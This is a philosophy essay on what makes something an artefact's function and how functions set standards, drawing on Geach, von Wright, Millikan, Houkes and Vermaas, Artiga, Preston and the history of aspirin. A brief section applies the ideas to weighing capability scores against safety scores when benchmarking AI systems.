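# Artefacts with several functions, and how to score an AI system that serves several purposes

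## What a function is, and how a function sets a standard

An artefact is an object that somebody made intentionally to serve some purpose. Hammers, plates, razors and medicines are artefacts, but salamanders and stars are not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact* splits this definition into three conditions and traces it to Aristotle, who separated things that exist by nature from things that exist by craft. Somebody has to produce the thing on purpose, which excludes the shavings a woodcarver leaves on the floor. The work has to modify some material, which excludes a stick that you pick up and throw for a dog. The thing also has to serve a purpose. Hammers clearly meet these conditions, but some cases are less clear, since a path that walkers wear into the grass unintentionally can look just like one that somebody trod deliberately. On a generous reading, the definition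 also includes intangible things such as software.

A function is what an item is for, or what it contributes to something larger; theories disagree about which. Houkes and Vermaas (2009) observe in *Artefacts in Analytic Metaphysics* that many philosophers who write about artefacts treat function as the main thing to say about them. These philosophers have proposed three sources of function. The first is the intention of whoever designed, made or uses the item. The second is the history of its kind, which people kept reproducing because earlier items did something useful. The third is what the item currently contributes to what a larger system can do.

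### Function, effect and goal

A laptop fan regularly cools the computer and makes a noise, but only the cooling is a function. Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* uses the fan, along with the heart, which pumps and also thumps, to set a minimum requirement for any theory of function: it must distinguish an item's functions from the other things the item happens to do. A fan that goes quiet but keeps the computer cool still works, while one that lets the computer overheat is broken even if it still hums.

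Usefulness doesn't turn an effect into a function either. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, gives the example of a rock star who smashes loudspeakers with an electric guitar. This is a rational use of the guitar if he wants them smashed, but it is not what guitars are for. De Ridder's more careful example is the Newcomen steam engine, an early engine that drove water pumps. The laws of steam and air pressure, the layout of boiler, valve and piston, and the way the parts move explain how the engine can drive a pump. They don't establish that it is *for* driving pumps, because they show equally well that it can tear things apart. Finding the function requires looking beyond the engine to its designers, its users or its history.

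Functions also differ from goals. A goal is something a person wants to bring about, and a function is the part an artefact plays in bringing it about. Crilly (2010), in *The roles that artefacts play*, says that people use artefacts and artefacts perform functions. The difference is easiest to see when a maker has goals that the customer doesn't share. Vaesen (2011), in *The functional bias of the dual nature of technical artefacts program*, describes a shop scale that the British firm W&T Avery introduced in 1983 and replaced in 1986. The replacement had four main components instead of eight, and workers could assemble it from one direction. Avery's goal was cheaper manufacture, and the scale's function, weighing goods in a shop, did not change.

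### Good of its kind

If we know what something is for, we know something about how to judge it. A pump that doesn't pump is failing at something, whereas a stone has no function to fail at. The word "good" similarly depends on the kind of thing being judged. Geach (1956), in *Good and Evil*, compares "red car" with "good car". Suppose you can see that a distant object is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes can see that it is a car. Together you know that it is a red car. You couldn't learn that it is a good car by combining one report that it is good with another that it is a car. Geach calls adjectives like "red" predicative and adjectives like "good" attributive. "Big" is also attributive, because a big flea is not a big animal.

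"Good" has no definite meaning until it is attached to a noun, and the noun for an artefact implies a purpose. Somebody who doesn't know that hygrometers measure humidity doesn't really know what "good hygrometer" means. Geach denies that this makes "good" ambiguous. No single number can be multiplied by every number to give its square, but each number still has a definite square. Similarly, what counts as good is settled once we know the kind of thing being judged. Geach also made the much stronger claim that nothing is ever just plain good. *Is anything just plain good?* (Almotahari and Hosein, 2014) reports that most philosophers who have replied to him object to that claim. Judging artefacts such as knives and hygrometers requires only the weaker claim that what counts as good depends on the kind of thing.

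Von Wright (1963), in *Instrumental and Technical Goodness*, a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness*, says that a good knife serves some purpose of knives well, but what counts as "well" depends on how the user wants the job done. If somebody carving meat wants the slices as smooth as possible, the knife that cuts more smoothly is the better one. Sharpness matters only because it usually causes smoothness. If the sharper knife tore the slices on some material, it would be the worse knife there, even if its owner believed otherwise. A person with small hands may also do better with a small handle for the same task, and that too is a matter of fact. Von Wright does not count mere liking, such as a man's preference for a knife because it was his grandfather's, since that preference has no bearing on how the knife cuts.

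An item can fall short of its standard by degrees, or it can malfunction, which means that it fails outright to do what it is supposed to do. Philosophers call what it is supposed to do its proper function. A worn-out light bulb is still for giving light, as De Ridder says, and that is why we can call it defective. Von Wright's definitions make this hard to say. He counts a thing as a member of its kind only if it can serve the kind's purpose, so a dead bulb would not be a bulb at all, and therefore not a bad one. De Ridder's usage seems the right one to keep, because people return a dead bulb to the shop on the grounds that it is a bulb and doesn't light. An item can also work as designed and still be poor. Vaesen mentions a copy of Microsoft Word 1.0, from 1983, which may run without a fault and still be a bad word processor by present requirements.

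An artefact can also go wrong by doing harm while it serves its purpose. Von Wright noticed that English speakers tend to call a hammer "poor" if its handle breaks, and "bad" if it drives the nails in efficiently but damages the wood. They use "poor" to judge how well a thing serves its purpose and "bad" to judge the other effects of using it. Vaesen gives the example of the Tricho System, which a Dr Geyser developed in the 1920s to remove unwanted hair by X-raying customers' faces for four minutes at a time, often weekly for months. It removed the hair but also caused skin cancer, and the American authorities eventually banned it.

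Vaesen thinks we should keep safety separate from the Tricho System's function, and gives two reasons. First, if the function was *safe* hair removal, the machine had a function it could never perform. If it was plain hair removal, while a modern razor's function is safe hair removal, then each is good at its own job and we have no grounds for calling the razor better. A function the machine could never perform is less awkward than it looks, because many philosophers already accept such functions, as in Artiga's stock case of an amulet against the evil eye. The second reason is stronger. A shaver should also not electrocute its owner, roar like an aeroplane, or teleport whatever it touches, and a description of its function that listed every such prohibition would never end and would tell us very little. On this view, some of the standards we hold an artefact to come from its function, and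 others come from other things we care about.

### Two functions, two standards

If a function brings a standard with it, an artefact with two functions may have two standards, though these can coincide in practice. If every knife that carved mutton better also carved pork better, one ranking of knives would serve both purposes. Von Wright considers a knife that carves mutton well and pork badly. He is willing to say that it is a good carving-knife in one respect and not in another, or that it is a good mutton-knife and a poor pork-knife, treating these as two kinds. He adds that it would be dogmatic to expect every kind to divide neatly into single-purpose kinds. Renaming the knife also does little to help a cook who must carve both meats with it.

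Aspirin is a real example, and a more interesting one, because one of its effects changes between being a side effect and being a function. Chemists at a Bayer laboratory in Wuppertal first made acetylsalicylic acid in a pure and stable form in 1897, and Bayer registered the name "Aspirin" in March 1899, according to *The 125th Anniversary of Aspirin*. The drug soon became known as a remedy for pain and fever, but for some seventy years nobody knew how it worked, which shows that one can know what a thing is for without knowing how it does it. John Vane and others then showed that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, substances involved in pain, fever and inflammation.

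Aspirin also acts on platelets, the blood cells that clump together to start a clot. It blocks their production of thromboxane, which sets off the clumping. According to *Variability in the Responsiveness to Low-Dose Aspirin*, researchers in the late 1960s described the result as a "minor hemostatic defect", a slight fault in the body's ability to stop bleeding, which is a fair description when aspirin is judged as a painkiller.

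Lawrence Craven, an American general practitioner, had by then noticed bleeding during dental work among people who took aspirin for pain. Elwood recounts in *The Aspirin Foundation Scientific Conference* that in 1950 Craven advised 8,000 friends and patients to take five grains a day (about a third of a gram) as a preventive. *Dental Extraction Can Be Performed Safely in Patients on Aspirin Therapy* cites an earlier group of 400 patients, none of whom had a heart attack between 1948 and 1950. These observations did not come from controlled trials, so they prove little by themselves. *Advances in Our Understanding of “Resistance” to Antiplatelet Agents* notes that Craven also warned of haemorrhage. Much better evidence came later. The pharmacological review *Aspirin* reports that, in people who already have cardiovascular disease, antiplatelet drugs cut the risk of a non-fatal heart attack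 or stroke by 25 to 30 per cent and the rate of vascular death by about 15 per cent.

Suppose a chemist produced a variant of aspirin that relieved pain just as well but left platelets alone. It would be an improvement for somebody with a headache who is about to have a tooth out, because it removes a bleeding risk, but useless for somebody who takes aspirin to prevent a second heart attack. Whether the variant is better than aspirin has no answer until a use is specified, for much the reason Geach gave about cars. A conflict remains even then, because the heart patient needs platelets to clump less in a diseased artery but normally in a cut finger. The same review lists separating these two effects among the major problems in clinical use. Doctors are still adjusting who should take the drug, and *Aspirin in the Modern Era of Cardiovascular Disease Prevention* describes its role as evolving.

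Nothing in the tablet changed between 1899 and 1950. It always affected clotting, but doctors only later began prescribing it for that effect. The theories differ on exactly when the effect became a function.

### Two claims that both go by the name of pluralism

Function pluralism, in the sense that philosophers dispute, is the claim that there are two correct concepts of function. This is a claim about the word "function", or about what the word refers to. People easily confuse it with claims that a particular thing has two functions, such as "Aspirin has two functions", which is a claim about aspirin.

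Neither claim implies the other. Artiga is a monist, who wants one account of what artefact functions are and appeals to Occam's razor (don't multiply senses without need), yet he accepts that an artefact can have central and peripheral functions. Beth Preston, a philosopher, holds that artefacts have functions in two different senses. Artiga objects that her view would give a hammer that only drives nails two functions, one from the history of hammers and one from what this hammer now contributes, and that both would be driving nails. Whether or not the objection is fair, the hammer has one job and needs one test. The problem of several standards arises when an artefact has several different jobs, as aspirin does, and a strict monist faces it too.

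### Scoring an AI system

People use the same AI system to write letters, correct computer code and answer medical questions, and they also expect it not to help with a poisoning. To compare such systems, developers and outside testers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the results. A capability score measures how well a system completes tasks. It might be the share of a hundred programming problems for which the system's code runs correctly. A safety score measures how far a system avoids harmful or forbidden behaviour, and might be the share of a hundred dangerous requests that it declines. In von Wright's vocabulary, a low capability score would be a sign that the system is poor, and a low safety score would be a sign that it is bad.

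Scores of this kind are evidence about a system, but they can mislead. Von Wright remarks that a brilliant record at medical school doesn't settle whether somebody is a good doctor, because a doctor's function is to cure the sick and examinations test something else. Tests can also disagree. He imagines a runner who breaks the record when running alone but regularly loses when running against others, perhaps from nerves. It hardly matters whether two tests measure one ability or two until they disagree. Then we have to say either that the man is good at one thing and bad at another, or that he is both good and not good at the same thing.

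Suppose one AI system solves 90 of the hundred programming problems and complies with 12 of the dangerous requests, while another solves 80 and complies with 2. A tester could combine each system's two results into one weighted score. The tester could instead set a limit on dangerous compliance, exclude any system that exceeds it, and rank the rest by capability. Or the tester could publish both results for both systems and leave the choice to the people using them. These procedures can put different systems first, and a reader who sees only the outcome may never learn why. What should be reported when a system has several standards to meet?

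## One theory of function for all artefacts

What we should demand of an artefact depends on its function, so a theory that identified every artefact's functions would also help settle which standards each one has to meet. Several philosophers think one theory can identify the functions of hammers, medicines and totem poles alike, but they disagree about which theory. They argue largely by testing each candidate theory on difficult cases, such as broken phones, prototypes that don't work yet and charms against the evil eye.

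### The case for a single theory

A corkscrew that can no longer open a bottle is malfunctioning. Supporters of a single theory say it still has its function, and they want the theory to explain how.

They also want function to sort artefacts into kinds. Many of our words, such as "screwdriver" and "paperclip", already seem to name artefacts by function, and Houkes and Vermaas (2009) note in *Produced to Use* that some philosophers treat function as the essence of an artefact. The evidence is mixed. Artiga cites a 1992 experiment in which the psychologists Malt and Johnson asked people to classify objects whose physical features didn't match their function. In many cases the physical features counted for more. So we probably sort artefacts only partly by function.

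The argument from unity is more general. If one property can account for everything we want to say about functions, a second sense of the word only adds complication. When an engineer says that a fan is for cooling and an anthropologist says that a totem pole is for holding a group together, a single theory lets us treat both as the same sort of claim and check them in the same sort of way. Artiga, who makes the argument, thinks a theory that can't explain malfunction has a serious problem, while a theory with two senses of "function" is just less neat. So unity can help us choose between two theories that handle the cases equally well, but it can't make up for handling them badly.

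Some philosophers want a still more unified theory of function, one that covers hearts as well as pumps. Bourgeois (2014) surveys that search in *Purpose and Design in Organisms and Artifacts* and finds serious faults in all the established candidates. Houkes and Vermaas (2010), in *Technical Functions*, set biology aside and start as an engineer would, by specifying what a theory of artefact functions must do. It should distinguish an artefact's few lasting functions from its passing, accidental ones, allow for malfunction, and give a new invention the function it intuitively has. It should also require some "measure of support" for any claim that an artefact has a function, even when the artefact is out of order.

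Artiga has a similar list but rejects the demand for support. He instead requires a theory to allow for artefacts with functions that nothing of their kind could ever perform. Philosophers call these phantom functions, and a charm against the evil eye is the usual example. No theory can fully satisfy both lists, because nothing supports the claim that the charm can do what people wear it for. The theories below disagree partly about which list to use.

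### Intention, history and causal role

On the simplest theory, an artefact has the function of doing F if and only if somebody designs, makes or uses it with the intention that it should do F. Umbrellas are for keeping off rain because that is what people make and carry them for. A defender of this theory has to say whose intentions count, and which ones. A company may produce a phone to enlarge its share of the market, and Houkes and Vermaas point out that this doesn't put the phone in a class of market-share-enlargers. Designers, makers and users are often groups, as *Doing Things with Things* observes, so the theory also needs an account of what a group intends.

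Intention is also not always enough to give an object a function. Artiga imagines deciding in his living room that the Eiffel Tower has the function of being a huge bird's nest. He concludes that an intention can confer a function only if the person has some control over the object. Some functions seem to need no intention. A totem pole may strengthen a group's identity although nobody in the group meant it to. The sociologist Robert Merton called such functions latent, and a purely intentional theory cannot account for them.

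The selection-history theory says that an artefact has the function of doing F if people have kept reproducing items of its kind because earlier ones did F. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed theories of this type, also called etiological theories, for biology, where hearts have the function of pumping because pumping helped our ancestors to survive. Eaton, in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, applies Millikan's model to artefacts and calls the appeal to makers' intentions "fatally flawed". The analogy with natural selection is loose, however, because people must have copied the artefact for what it does, but it need not have beaten any competitors. Artiga remarks that his umbrella would have the same function if no other model had ever been on the market. Millikan herself (2021) calls argument over *the* correct analysis of function "quite pointless" and presents her own notion as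 one of two that biologists can use.

The phrase "items of its kind" raises a difficulty. Nanay (2013), in *Artifact Categorization and the Modal Theory of Artifact Function*, objects that we must know which earlier items were corkscrews before we can use the theory to say what this corkscrew is for. If something is a corkscrew because of its function, the explanation is circular. A defender can answer that makers copy one corkscrew from another, and that the chain of copying determines which items belong together. That seems a fair answer, but a defender who gives it can no longer claim that function sorts artefacts into kinds, since copying now does that.

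In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) rejected the assumption, behind most earlier work, that stating a thing's function explains why it is there. In his example, an ancient building collapsed and a fragment of stone lodged upright in a zodiac mosaic. The local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. The fragment's function is to cast the shadow, but nobody put it there for that purpose. For Cummins, a part's function helps to explain what the whole can do.

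*Dispositionalism and Dysfunction* sets out his definition, which involves an item x, a system S that contains it, and an analysis A of how S does something, ψ. The function of x in S is to φ, relative to A, if and only if x can φ in S and A properly accounts for S's capacity to ψ partly by citing x's capacity to φ. Suppose S is a laptop and x is its fan. The laptop can run for hours without overheating (ψ), and a good analysis of how it does so will mention that the fan can move air (φ). Moving air is therefore the fan's function relative to that analysis.

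The definition lets many effects count as functions. A laptop can also give away its owner's hiding place, and the fan's hum contributes to that, so the hum would count as a function of the fan. Cummins can reply that the analysis has to be appropriate, and that nobody needs an analysis to see how a noisy machine makes a noise. Bourgeois thinks that such restrictions don't work, and that nearly any effect in a moderately complex system could still count as a function.

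### The ICE theory

Houkes and Vermaas built their theory out of these three. They named it ICE, after the intentional, causal-role and evolutionist theories ("evolutionist" is their word for selection-history theories), and put the I first because they side mainly with intention. They start from what people do with artefacts. Somebody who wants coffee puts water in the pot, fills a filter with ground coffee, and carries on until there is a fresh cup. A series of actions like this, which aims at a goal and involves handling objects, is a use plan. The plan for making coffee is a use plan for the pot, the filter and the coffee.

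The theory says when a person is justified in ascribing a function to something. According to Houkes and Vermaas, an agent *a* justifiably ascribes the capacity to φ to an item *x* as a function, relative to a use plan *p* and an account *A*, if and only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. *a* believes that *x* can φ.
2. *a* believes that *p* achieves its goals partly because *x* can φ.
3. *a* can justify both of these beliefs by appeal to *A*.
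4. *a* has passed *p* on to other people and vouched for these beliefs, or else has received *p* along with testimony that its designer holds them.

Suppose a shopkeeper sells you a paper filter and explains a plan for making coffee with it. She believes that the paper lets water through and holds the grounds back, and that this is part of why the plan produces drinkable coffee. Her account *A* might be some knowledge of how porous paper behaves, or years of making coffee. She has told you the plan and vouched for it, so she can justifiably say that the filter is for holding back the grounds. She can also justify the belief that the filter turns brown, but browning is not a function because it doesn't help make the coffee.

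In this theory, anyone who works out a use plan and communicates it counts as a designer, even if they never make an object. Houkes and Vermaas include Alexander Graham Bell, who, they say, developed the telephone to help people who were hard of hearing. They also include the engineers who adapted it for general communication and the parents who leave a line open to listen to a sleeping child.

### Four hard cases

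The table gives each theory's verdict on four kinds of object, before its defenders have had a chance to reply.

| Theory | Prototype that doesn't work yet | Broken item | Device that never could work | Familiar object, new use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | Has a function | Keeps its function | Has a function | Gains a function at once, if users' intentions count |
| Selection-history | Has none | Keeps its function | Has none | Gains one after people reproduce it for the new effect |
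| Causal-role | Has none | Loses its function | Has none | Gains one as soon as it contributes |
| ICE | Has one while the designer has grounds to expect success | Keeps it only if somebody can still justify the belief that it has the capacity | Has none without a supporting account | Gains one when somebody justifies and communicates a plan |

Artiga's example of a prototype is an early zipper. Its inventor, Gideon Sundback, might have thought that it was for binding two edges together but didn't work yet. The intentional theory supports that view, but the selection-history theory doesn't, since there were no earlier zippers whose success could explain this one. Millikan replies that an item can derive a function from the intention behind it. Intentions have a history of their own, and their function is to bring about what people intend, so something a person makes to fasten clothes inherits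 that function. This covers the zipper, but Artiga objects, as he did about Preston's hammer, that it gives an ordinary umbrella the same function twice. Millikan's reply also makes the selection-history theory depend on intentions in the very case that the intentional theory already handled well.

The answer is more complicated under ICE. If Sundback had sound reasons to expect the teeth to hold, and had shown his partners how to use the zipper, he could justifiably say that it was for fastening, even if the teeth then slipped. After seeing them slip, he would no longer believe that this zipper could fasten anything. Unless he thought he could fix it, he could then say only what the next version would be for. The fourth condition also seems too strict for an inventor working alone, who may know what a new device is for before telling anybody.

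The selection-history theory handles broken items best, because damage to a corkscrew can't change what earlier corkscrews did. Broken items are a serious problem for Cummins. On his theory, an item must be able to φ to have φ-ing as its function, so a corkscrew that can't open bottles no longer has that function and can't be failing at it. His supporters can accept this. Bourgeois describes their account as a minimal one that deliberately leaves out purposes and standards and keeps only an item's effects on a system. This is consistent, but it gives up the idea that a function sets a standard, which is most of the reason to consult a theory of function when judging whether an artefact is any good.

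ICE has trouble with permanently broken items. Artiga describes a phone whose motherboard is so damaged that he doesn't expect it ever to work again, but he would still say that it has a function. By his account, Houkes and Vermaas answer that the phone keeps its function as long as somebody could repair it. He objects that a phone could then lose or regain its function depending on what technicians elsewhere know how to do, and that "repair" already implies a function to restore. A dead light bulb is a harder case, since it still counts as defective although nobody repairs light bulbs.

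Houkes and Vermaas give a better answer in their own treatment of use plans. A customer who returns a dead bulb has followed the manufacturer's plan, and the bulb didn't give light as the manufacturer had led her to expect. She has grounds for complaint whether or not we say that the bulb still has a function. Houkes and Vermaas even call the notion of function redundant in explaining malfunction and proper use, because use plans already explain both. If they are right, a function sets a standard only because it belongs to a plan, and when we ask what an artefact ought to do, we should ask which plan we are judging it by.

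The theories differ most on phantom functions. Besides amulets, the examples include feng shui mirrors, which are for deflecting an energy called qi, and a time machine that an inventor claimed to have built in 2013. Artiga says the newspapers that reported the time machine doubted that it could work, but not what it was for. The intentional theory implies that such objects do have these functions, as Artiga wants. The selection-history theory seems unable to imply this, since no mirror has ever deflected any qi, and Beth Preston concludes that phantom functions refute it.

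*Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function* defends the theory and argues that it can account for these cases. One possible defence is that people keep making the mirrors because the mirrors do something else, such as reassure their owners. The mirrors would then have a real function, though not the one buyers and sellers would name. Preston has also proposed her own criterion, which lets a phantom function be a proper function. Holm (2017), in *The Problem of Phantom Functions*, replies that her criterion can't explain why an item *ought* to do something its structure prevents it from doing.

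Houkes and Vermaas would say that nobody is justified in ascribing these functions, because nothing supports the belief that the mirror or the amulet can perform them. Artiga thinks this gets ordinary speech wrong. His example is Oscillococcinum, a homeopathic remedy whose makers dilute duck liver and heart to one part in 10⁴⁰⁰ of water. He argues that when scientists say it doesn't work, they assume that it is for treating the sick and mean that it can't treat them.

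Defenders of ICE can reasonably reply that scientists can report what the makers sell the remedy for without ascribing that function to it themselves. People who say "it's for treating illness" in conversation are usually doing both. Artiga accepts that ICE is a theory about when people are justified in ascribing functions, and that his is about which functions things have, so the two don't compete directly. Under ICE, critics of the remedy can still say that the plan of taking it won't achieve its goal. A different question remains open for ICE, because a believer could offer homeopathic doctrine as the account *A* and then justify the ascription relative to it. Unless there is some limit on what can serve as an account, the demand for support excludes very little.

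New uses are much more common than phantom functions. Nanay says the Slinky began as a tension spring for a horsepower monitor on naval battleships, and it is now a toy that walks down stairs. Spencer Silver was trying to develop a very strong adhesive when he came up with the weak one used on Post-it notes. An intentional theory based only on designers' intentions gets both cases wrong, and one that includes every user's intentions has to explain why a passing whim doesn't count.

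The other theories each give a different date for when preventing clots became a function of aspirin. On the causal-role theory, it could count as a function from the start, because aspirin always had that effect. Under ICE, the date is 1950, the year of Craven's advice to his patients, if his observations were good enough to justify that advice. If they were not, the date is that of the later trials. On the selection-history theory, preventing clots became a function only once companies were producing tablets because of that effect.

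None of these theories gives the intuitive answer in every case. Artiga's own proposal combines intention and history. In a paradigm case of an artefact with function F, somebody with control over the artefact intends it to do F, and people have reproduced artefacts of its type because they did F. An artefact that meets only one of these conditions still has a function, but is a less central case. A hammer meets both conditions, an amulet only the one about intention, and a totem pole only the one about reproduction. The proposal covers all four hard cases, since prototypes and phantom devices meet the intention condition, broken items can meet either condition, and new uses count because users intend them.

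A sceptic will say that the theory handles these cases by putting two theories under one name. Artiga compares the concept of function to the concept of a bird. Typical birds fly, have feathers and lay eggs, and we don't decide that "bird" has several senses when we meet a penguin. The comparison has some force, because people mostly copy things that do what they want, so intention and reproduction tend to go together. It is less convincing for the totem pole and the amulet, which have neither condition in common and seem to have functions for different reasons.

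### Nanay's modal theory

Nanay wants to define an artefact's function without mentioning its past or its kind. He calls his theory modal, meaning that it concerns possibility and necessity, because it depends on what would happen if things were slightly different. The theory compares possible situations, fairly close to the actual one, in which an artefact does F. If the situations where doing F serves the user's goals are closer to the actual one than those where it doesn't, then F is a function of the artefact. A broken corkscrew still has the function of opening bottles because opening them would serve its owner's goals, and it malfunctions because it doesn't open them.

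Being useful once is not enough to give an object a function. Nanay imagines using his laptop to hold a door open while he moves into a new apartment. The laptop serves his purpose, but if circumstances were slightly different, it could hold the door open without serving any purpose of his. If he liked having it there and left it for good, being a doorstop would become one of its functions. The theory therefore explains broken items and new uses well. It seems not to explain the amulet well, because a situation in which the amulet wards off the evil eye is not close to the actual one.

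The theory began in biology, and its critics have mostly attacked it there. Leahy and Huber (2017), in *Two arguments for the etiological theory over the modal theory*, raise two internal problems for the biological version. They also give an account of how items lose functions, which is meant to protect the selection-history theory from an objection raised by defenders of the modal theory. For artefacts, the main worry is that a thing's function depends too much on which situations count as close. Nanay doesn't regard this as a defect, since he thinks the functions we attribute to a thing vary with our practical interests.

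### One theory, many functions

Under the selection-history theory, a thing has two functions if people reproduce it for two of its effects. Under ICE, an artefact has roughly as many functions as justified use plans. Aspirin has at least two such plans: people take a high dose occasionally for a headache, and people at risk of a heart attack take a lower dose every day. Because the plans have different goals, Houkes and Vermaas say the same tablet is a painkiller in one and a blood thinner in the other. Plans can also go out of use. Plate armour lost its original purpose and acquired new ones, and an airliner becomes a museum piece when it goes on exhibit.

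Counting plans is not always easy. One person dips a tea bag up and down in a cup, and another leaves it to draw in a pot. The actions differ enough to make two plans, but it would be odd to say that the tea bag has changed its function. Houkes and Vermaas admit that their criteria for telling plans apart are incomplete, and they accept some vagueness. That seems reasonable as long as nothing important depends on the exact number. We don't need the number for aspirin, because its two plans differ in goal and dose, and anybody choosing a tablet has to know which plan they are following.

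### Proper and improper use

If every justified plan for using an artefact gives it a function, then a chair has the function of supporting someone who is changing a light bulb. Houkes and Vermaas accept this in their ICE theory, and they distinguish that use from sitting by the social standing of the two plans. They define proper use as carrying out a use plan that has become a social institution, usually because acknowledged designers developed and communicated it. Rational use means carrying out a plan that makes practical sense.

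Proper use and rational use often coincide, but they don't have to. Opening a tin of paint with a screwdriver is rational, though it is not what screwdrivers are properly for. Following the instructions for a badly designed appliance is proper use, but it may achieve nothing. Penalties for improper use vary widely. Houkes and Vermaas point out that people hardly object if you stand on a chair to reach a bulb, while driving a car through a shopfront to rob the shop is a crime. Between these extremes, many manufacturers void the warranty if the customer has used the product improperly.

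Designers can draw this line because users depend on what designers tell them. Hardly anybody could work out from the look of a tablet what it treats or how often to take it. *Knowledge of artefact functions* (2006) argues that what we know about an artefact's proper function comes mainly from testimony, within a social division of labour. Some people work out how to use a thing and vouch for it, and the rest of us take their word. They describe the thing and also tell users how they *ought* to treat it. On a tablet's label, the weight of the active ingredient is a description, while "one a day, with food" is an instruction. A patient harmed while following that instruction has a much stronger complaint than one harmed by taking ten at once, because the manufacturer vouched for the use that caused the harm.

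Designers do not have the final say on proper use. Houkes and Vermaas accept that designers make mistakes, which can discredit both the plan and the designers' standing as experts. Proper use can also change without the original makers, as it did when doctors adopted daily aspirin, and it can vary from place to place. Some stretches of the Rhine are reserved for industrial cooling and closed to swimmers, while others are open to swimmers and closed to industrial waste. Mobile phones and electronic organisers are harder cases because manufacturers keep adding features to them. Houkes and Vermaas say that such devices have a place in many definite use plans, or clearly in none, and that the setting in which people use them is "very open-ended".

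## Two kinds of function in the same artefact

Plates are for holding food, but people also stand potted plants on them, and cooks stack them on tofu or sliced aubergine to press out the water. Beth Preston uses these examples in her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on artefacts. She thinks we need two concepts of function to say both that a plate works well as a saucer under a geranium and that this isn't what plates are for.

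In "Why Is a Wing Like a Spoon?" (1998), Preston argued that one artefact can have two kinds of function. Its proper function comes from its history, as in Millikan's theory. Holding food is the proper function of plates because people have kept making them for that purpose. Its system function is what it currently contributes to something larger, as in Cummins's theory. A plate under a geranium, for example, helps to keep the windowsill dry. In Preston's chapter of *Doing Things with Things*, spoons have the proper function of stirring and carrying food, and opening a tin of cocoa with one is a system function.

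Wings, like spoons, can have both kinds of function. A wing is for flying, but it can also serve as a sunshade. Some fishing birds hold their wings out over the water, and the shadow helps them see their prey. Schwartz (2004), in *An Alternative to Conceptual Analysis in the Function Debate*, mentions this as a standard example of an exaptation, a trait that is useful in a way natural selection may never have favoured.

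### Why neither theory can replace the other

With system functions alone, we would lose the idea of malfunction, as the last section explained. *Biofunctions* (Millikan, 2021) gives the example of clouds, which produce the rain that refills lakes and rivers. Producing rain is therefore their function in Cummins's sense, but nothing has gone wrong with a cloud that passes over without raining. A deaf ear, by contrast, is still for hearing. Only a spoon's proper function explains why it is a bad spoon if its bowl leaks soup, but not if its handle bends when you lever up a lid with it.

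If we instead kept only the historical kind of function, we would have to stretch it to cover useful effects that nothing was ever selected for. Millikan tried this in 1993 with sea turtles, whose rear flippers evolved for swimming but also dig the holes where females bury their eggs. If turtles never differed in any heritable way in how well their flippers dug, selection can't have favoured the flippers for digging. Millikan proposed that digging was a proper function anyway, because the flippers had to keep doing it while selection was shaping the turtle's other traits. Preston objected in her 1998 paper that this counts too many effects as proper functions. Schwartz gives the example of a flying fish, whose weight brings it back down to the water. The fish depends on that, but it seems wrong to say that its weight is *for* that. Millikan withdrew the proposal in 1999.

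A more tempting way to extend the historical account of function to artefacts is to let them inherit functions from whatever produced them. A chameleon may turn a shade of brown that no chameleon has been before. Millikan says the shade still has the function of hiding the animal, because the colour-changing mechanism is for hiding chameleons. She calls this a derived proper function, and a new invention such as Sundback's zipper gets one from its maker's intention.

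Preston leaves derived functions out of her theory. If an intention were enough to give an artefact a function, anybody who picked up a spoon meaning to open a tin would give it the function of opening tins, and we could no longer separate what spoons are for from what people happen to do with them. Karen Neander, who thinks intentions can do this, accepts that a woman who bangs in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function. Biologists could tolerate a blurred distinction between function and use, since animals don't often put their parts to new uses, though pigeons in laboratories do peck buttons for food. The problem is more serious for artefacts, because people put them to new uses all the time.

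Millikan lists Preston's paper among those that overlook or misunderstand derived functions, and she seems to have an answer to it. The chameleon's mechanism produces the brown, and Sundback's intention produced the zipper, but somebody who opens a tin with an ordinary spoon hasn't produced a spoon. Millikan gives derived functions to activities as well as to artefacts, so she could say that the levering is for opening the tin and the spoon is still for stirring. This answer stops working if the cook files the handle flat so that it fits under lids. The cook has then made something, and on Millikan's account the cook's intention gives it a new proper function at once. Preston would call it a system function until other people copy the spoon, and the same disagreement comes up with every invention.

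### From system function to proper function

A system function can become a proper one. Suppose cocoa starts to come in tins with tight lids, and somebody finds that a spoon handle will lift them. Most households pick up the trick, but opening tins is still only a system function, because people would have bought the same spoons anyway. Then some buyers begin to choose spoons with stiff handles, and the shops reorder those. Stiff-handled spoons now exist partly because earlier ones opened tins, so opening tins has become a proper function, and a stiff-handled spoon that bends under its first lid is defective.

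The spoon can gain its new function without anyone deciding that it should, and the change has no exact date. The spoon also keeps its old function, so it now has two standards to meet. A thick, stiff handle might make it better for opening tins but worse for eating soup.

Preston later changed what an artefact's history has to contain to give it a proper function. In *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective*, she argues that philosophers were wrong to carry selection and fitness over from biology, because selection doesn't pick out proper functions correctly and fitness has no counterpart in culture. She recommends looking instead at how people reproduce and use things. Her 2009 definition, which Crilly quotes, is roughly that an artefact has the proper function of producing an effect if that effect helps explain the dominant ways people have used earlier items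 of its type, and if this use helped keep such items in production. Artiga's umbrella, which needed no competitors, easily meets this condition.

The definition refers to dominant patterns, in the plural, so an artefact can have more than one proper function. But the word "dominant" is also hard to apply to a minority's use. Suppose one buyer in twenty wants a spoon for opening tins, and a manufacturer keeps making one model just for them. That use explains why the model exists, but it is far from dominant among spoons. If we treat the model as its own type, however, the use is dominant. Whether a minority's use counts therefore depends on how finely we divide artefacts into types, which the definition doesn't specify.

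Glenn Parsons and Allen Carlson, who write about the beauty of functional things, give buyers an even larger role in determining function. *Properness and Pluralism in Functional Beauty* (2024) reports their view that a thing has a proper function, whatever its designer intended, if things of its kind exist now because earlier ones met a need or want in the marketplace by performing that function.

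A natural objection is that demand explains why a thing exists but not what it *ought* to do. Suppose people keep buying a large car because it impresses the neighbours. On the marketplace definition, impressing the neighbours is one of the car's proper functions, so a car that doesn't impress them is failing at one of its functions, even though most mechanics would say there is nothing wrong with it.

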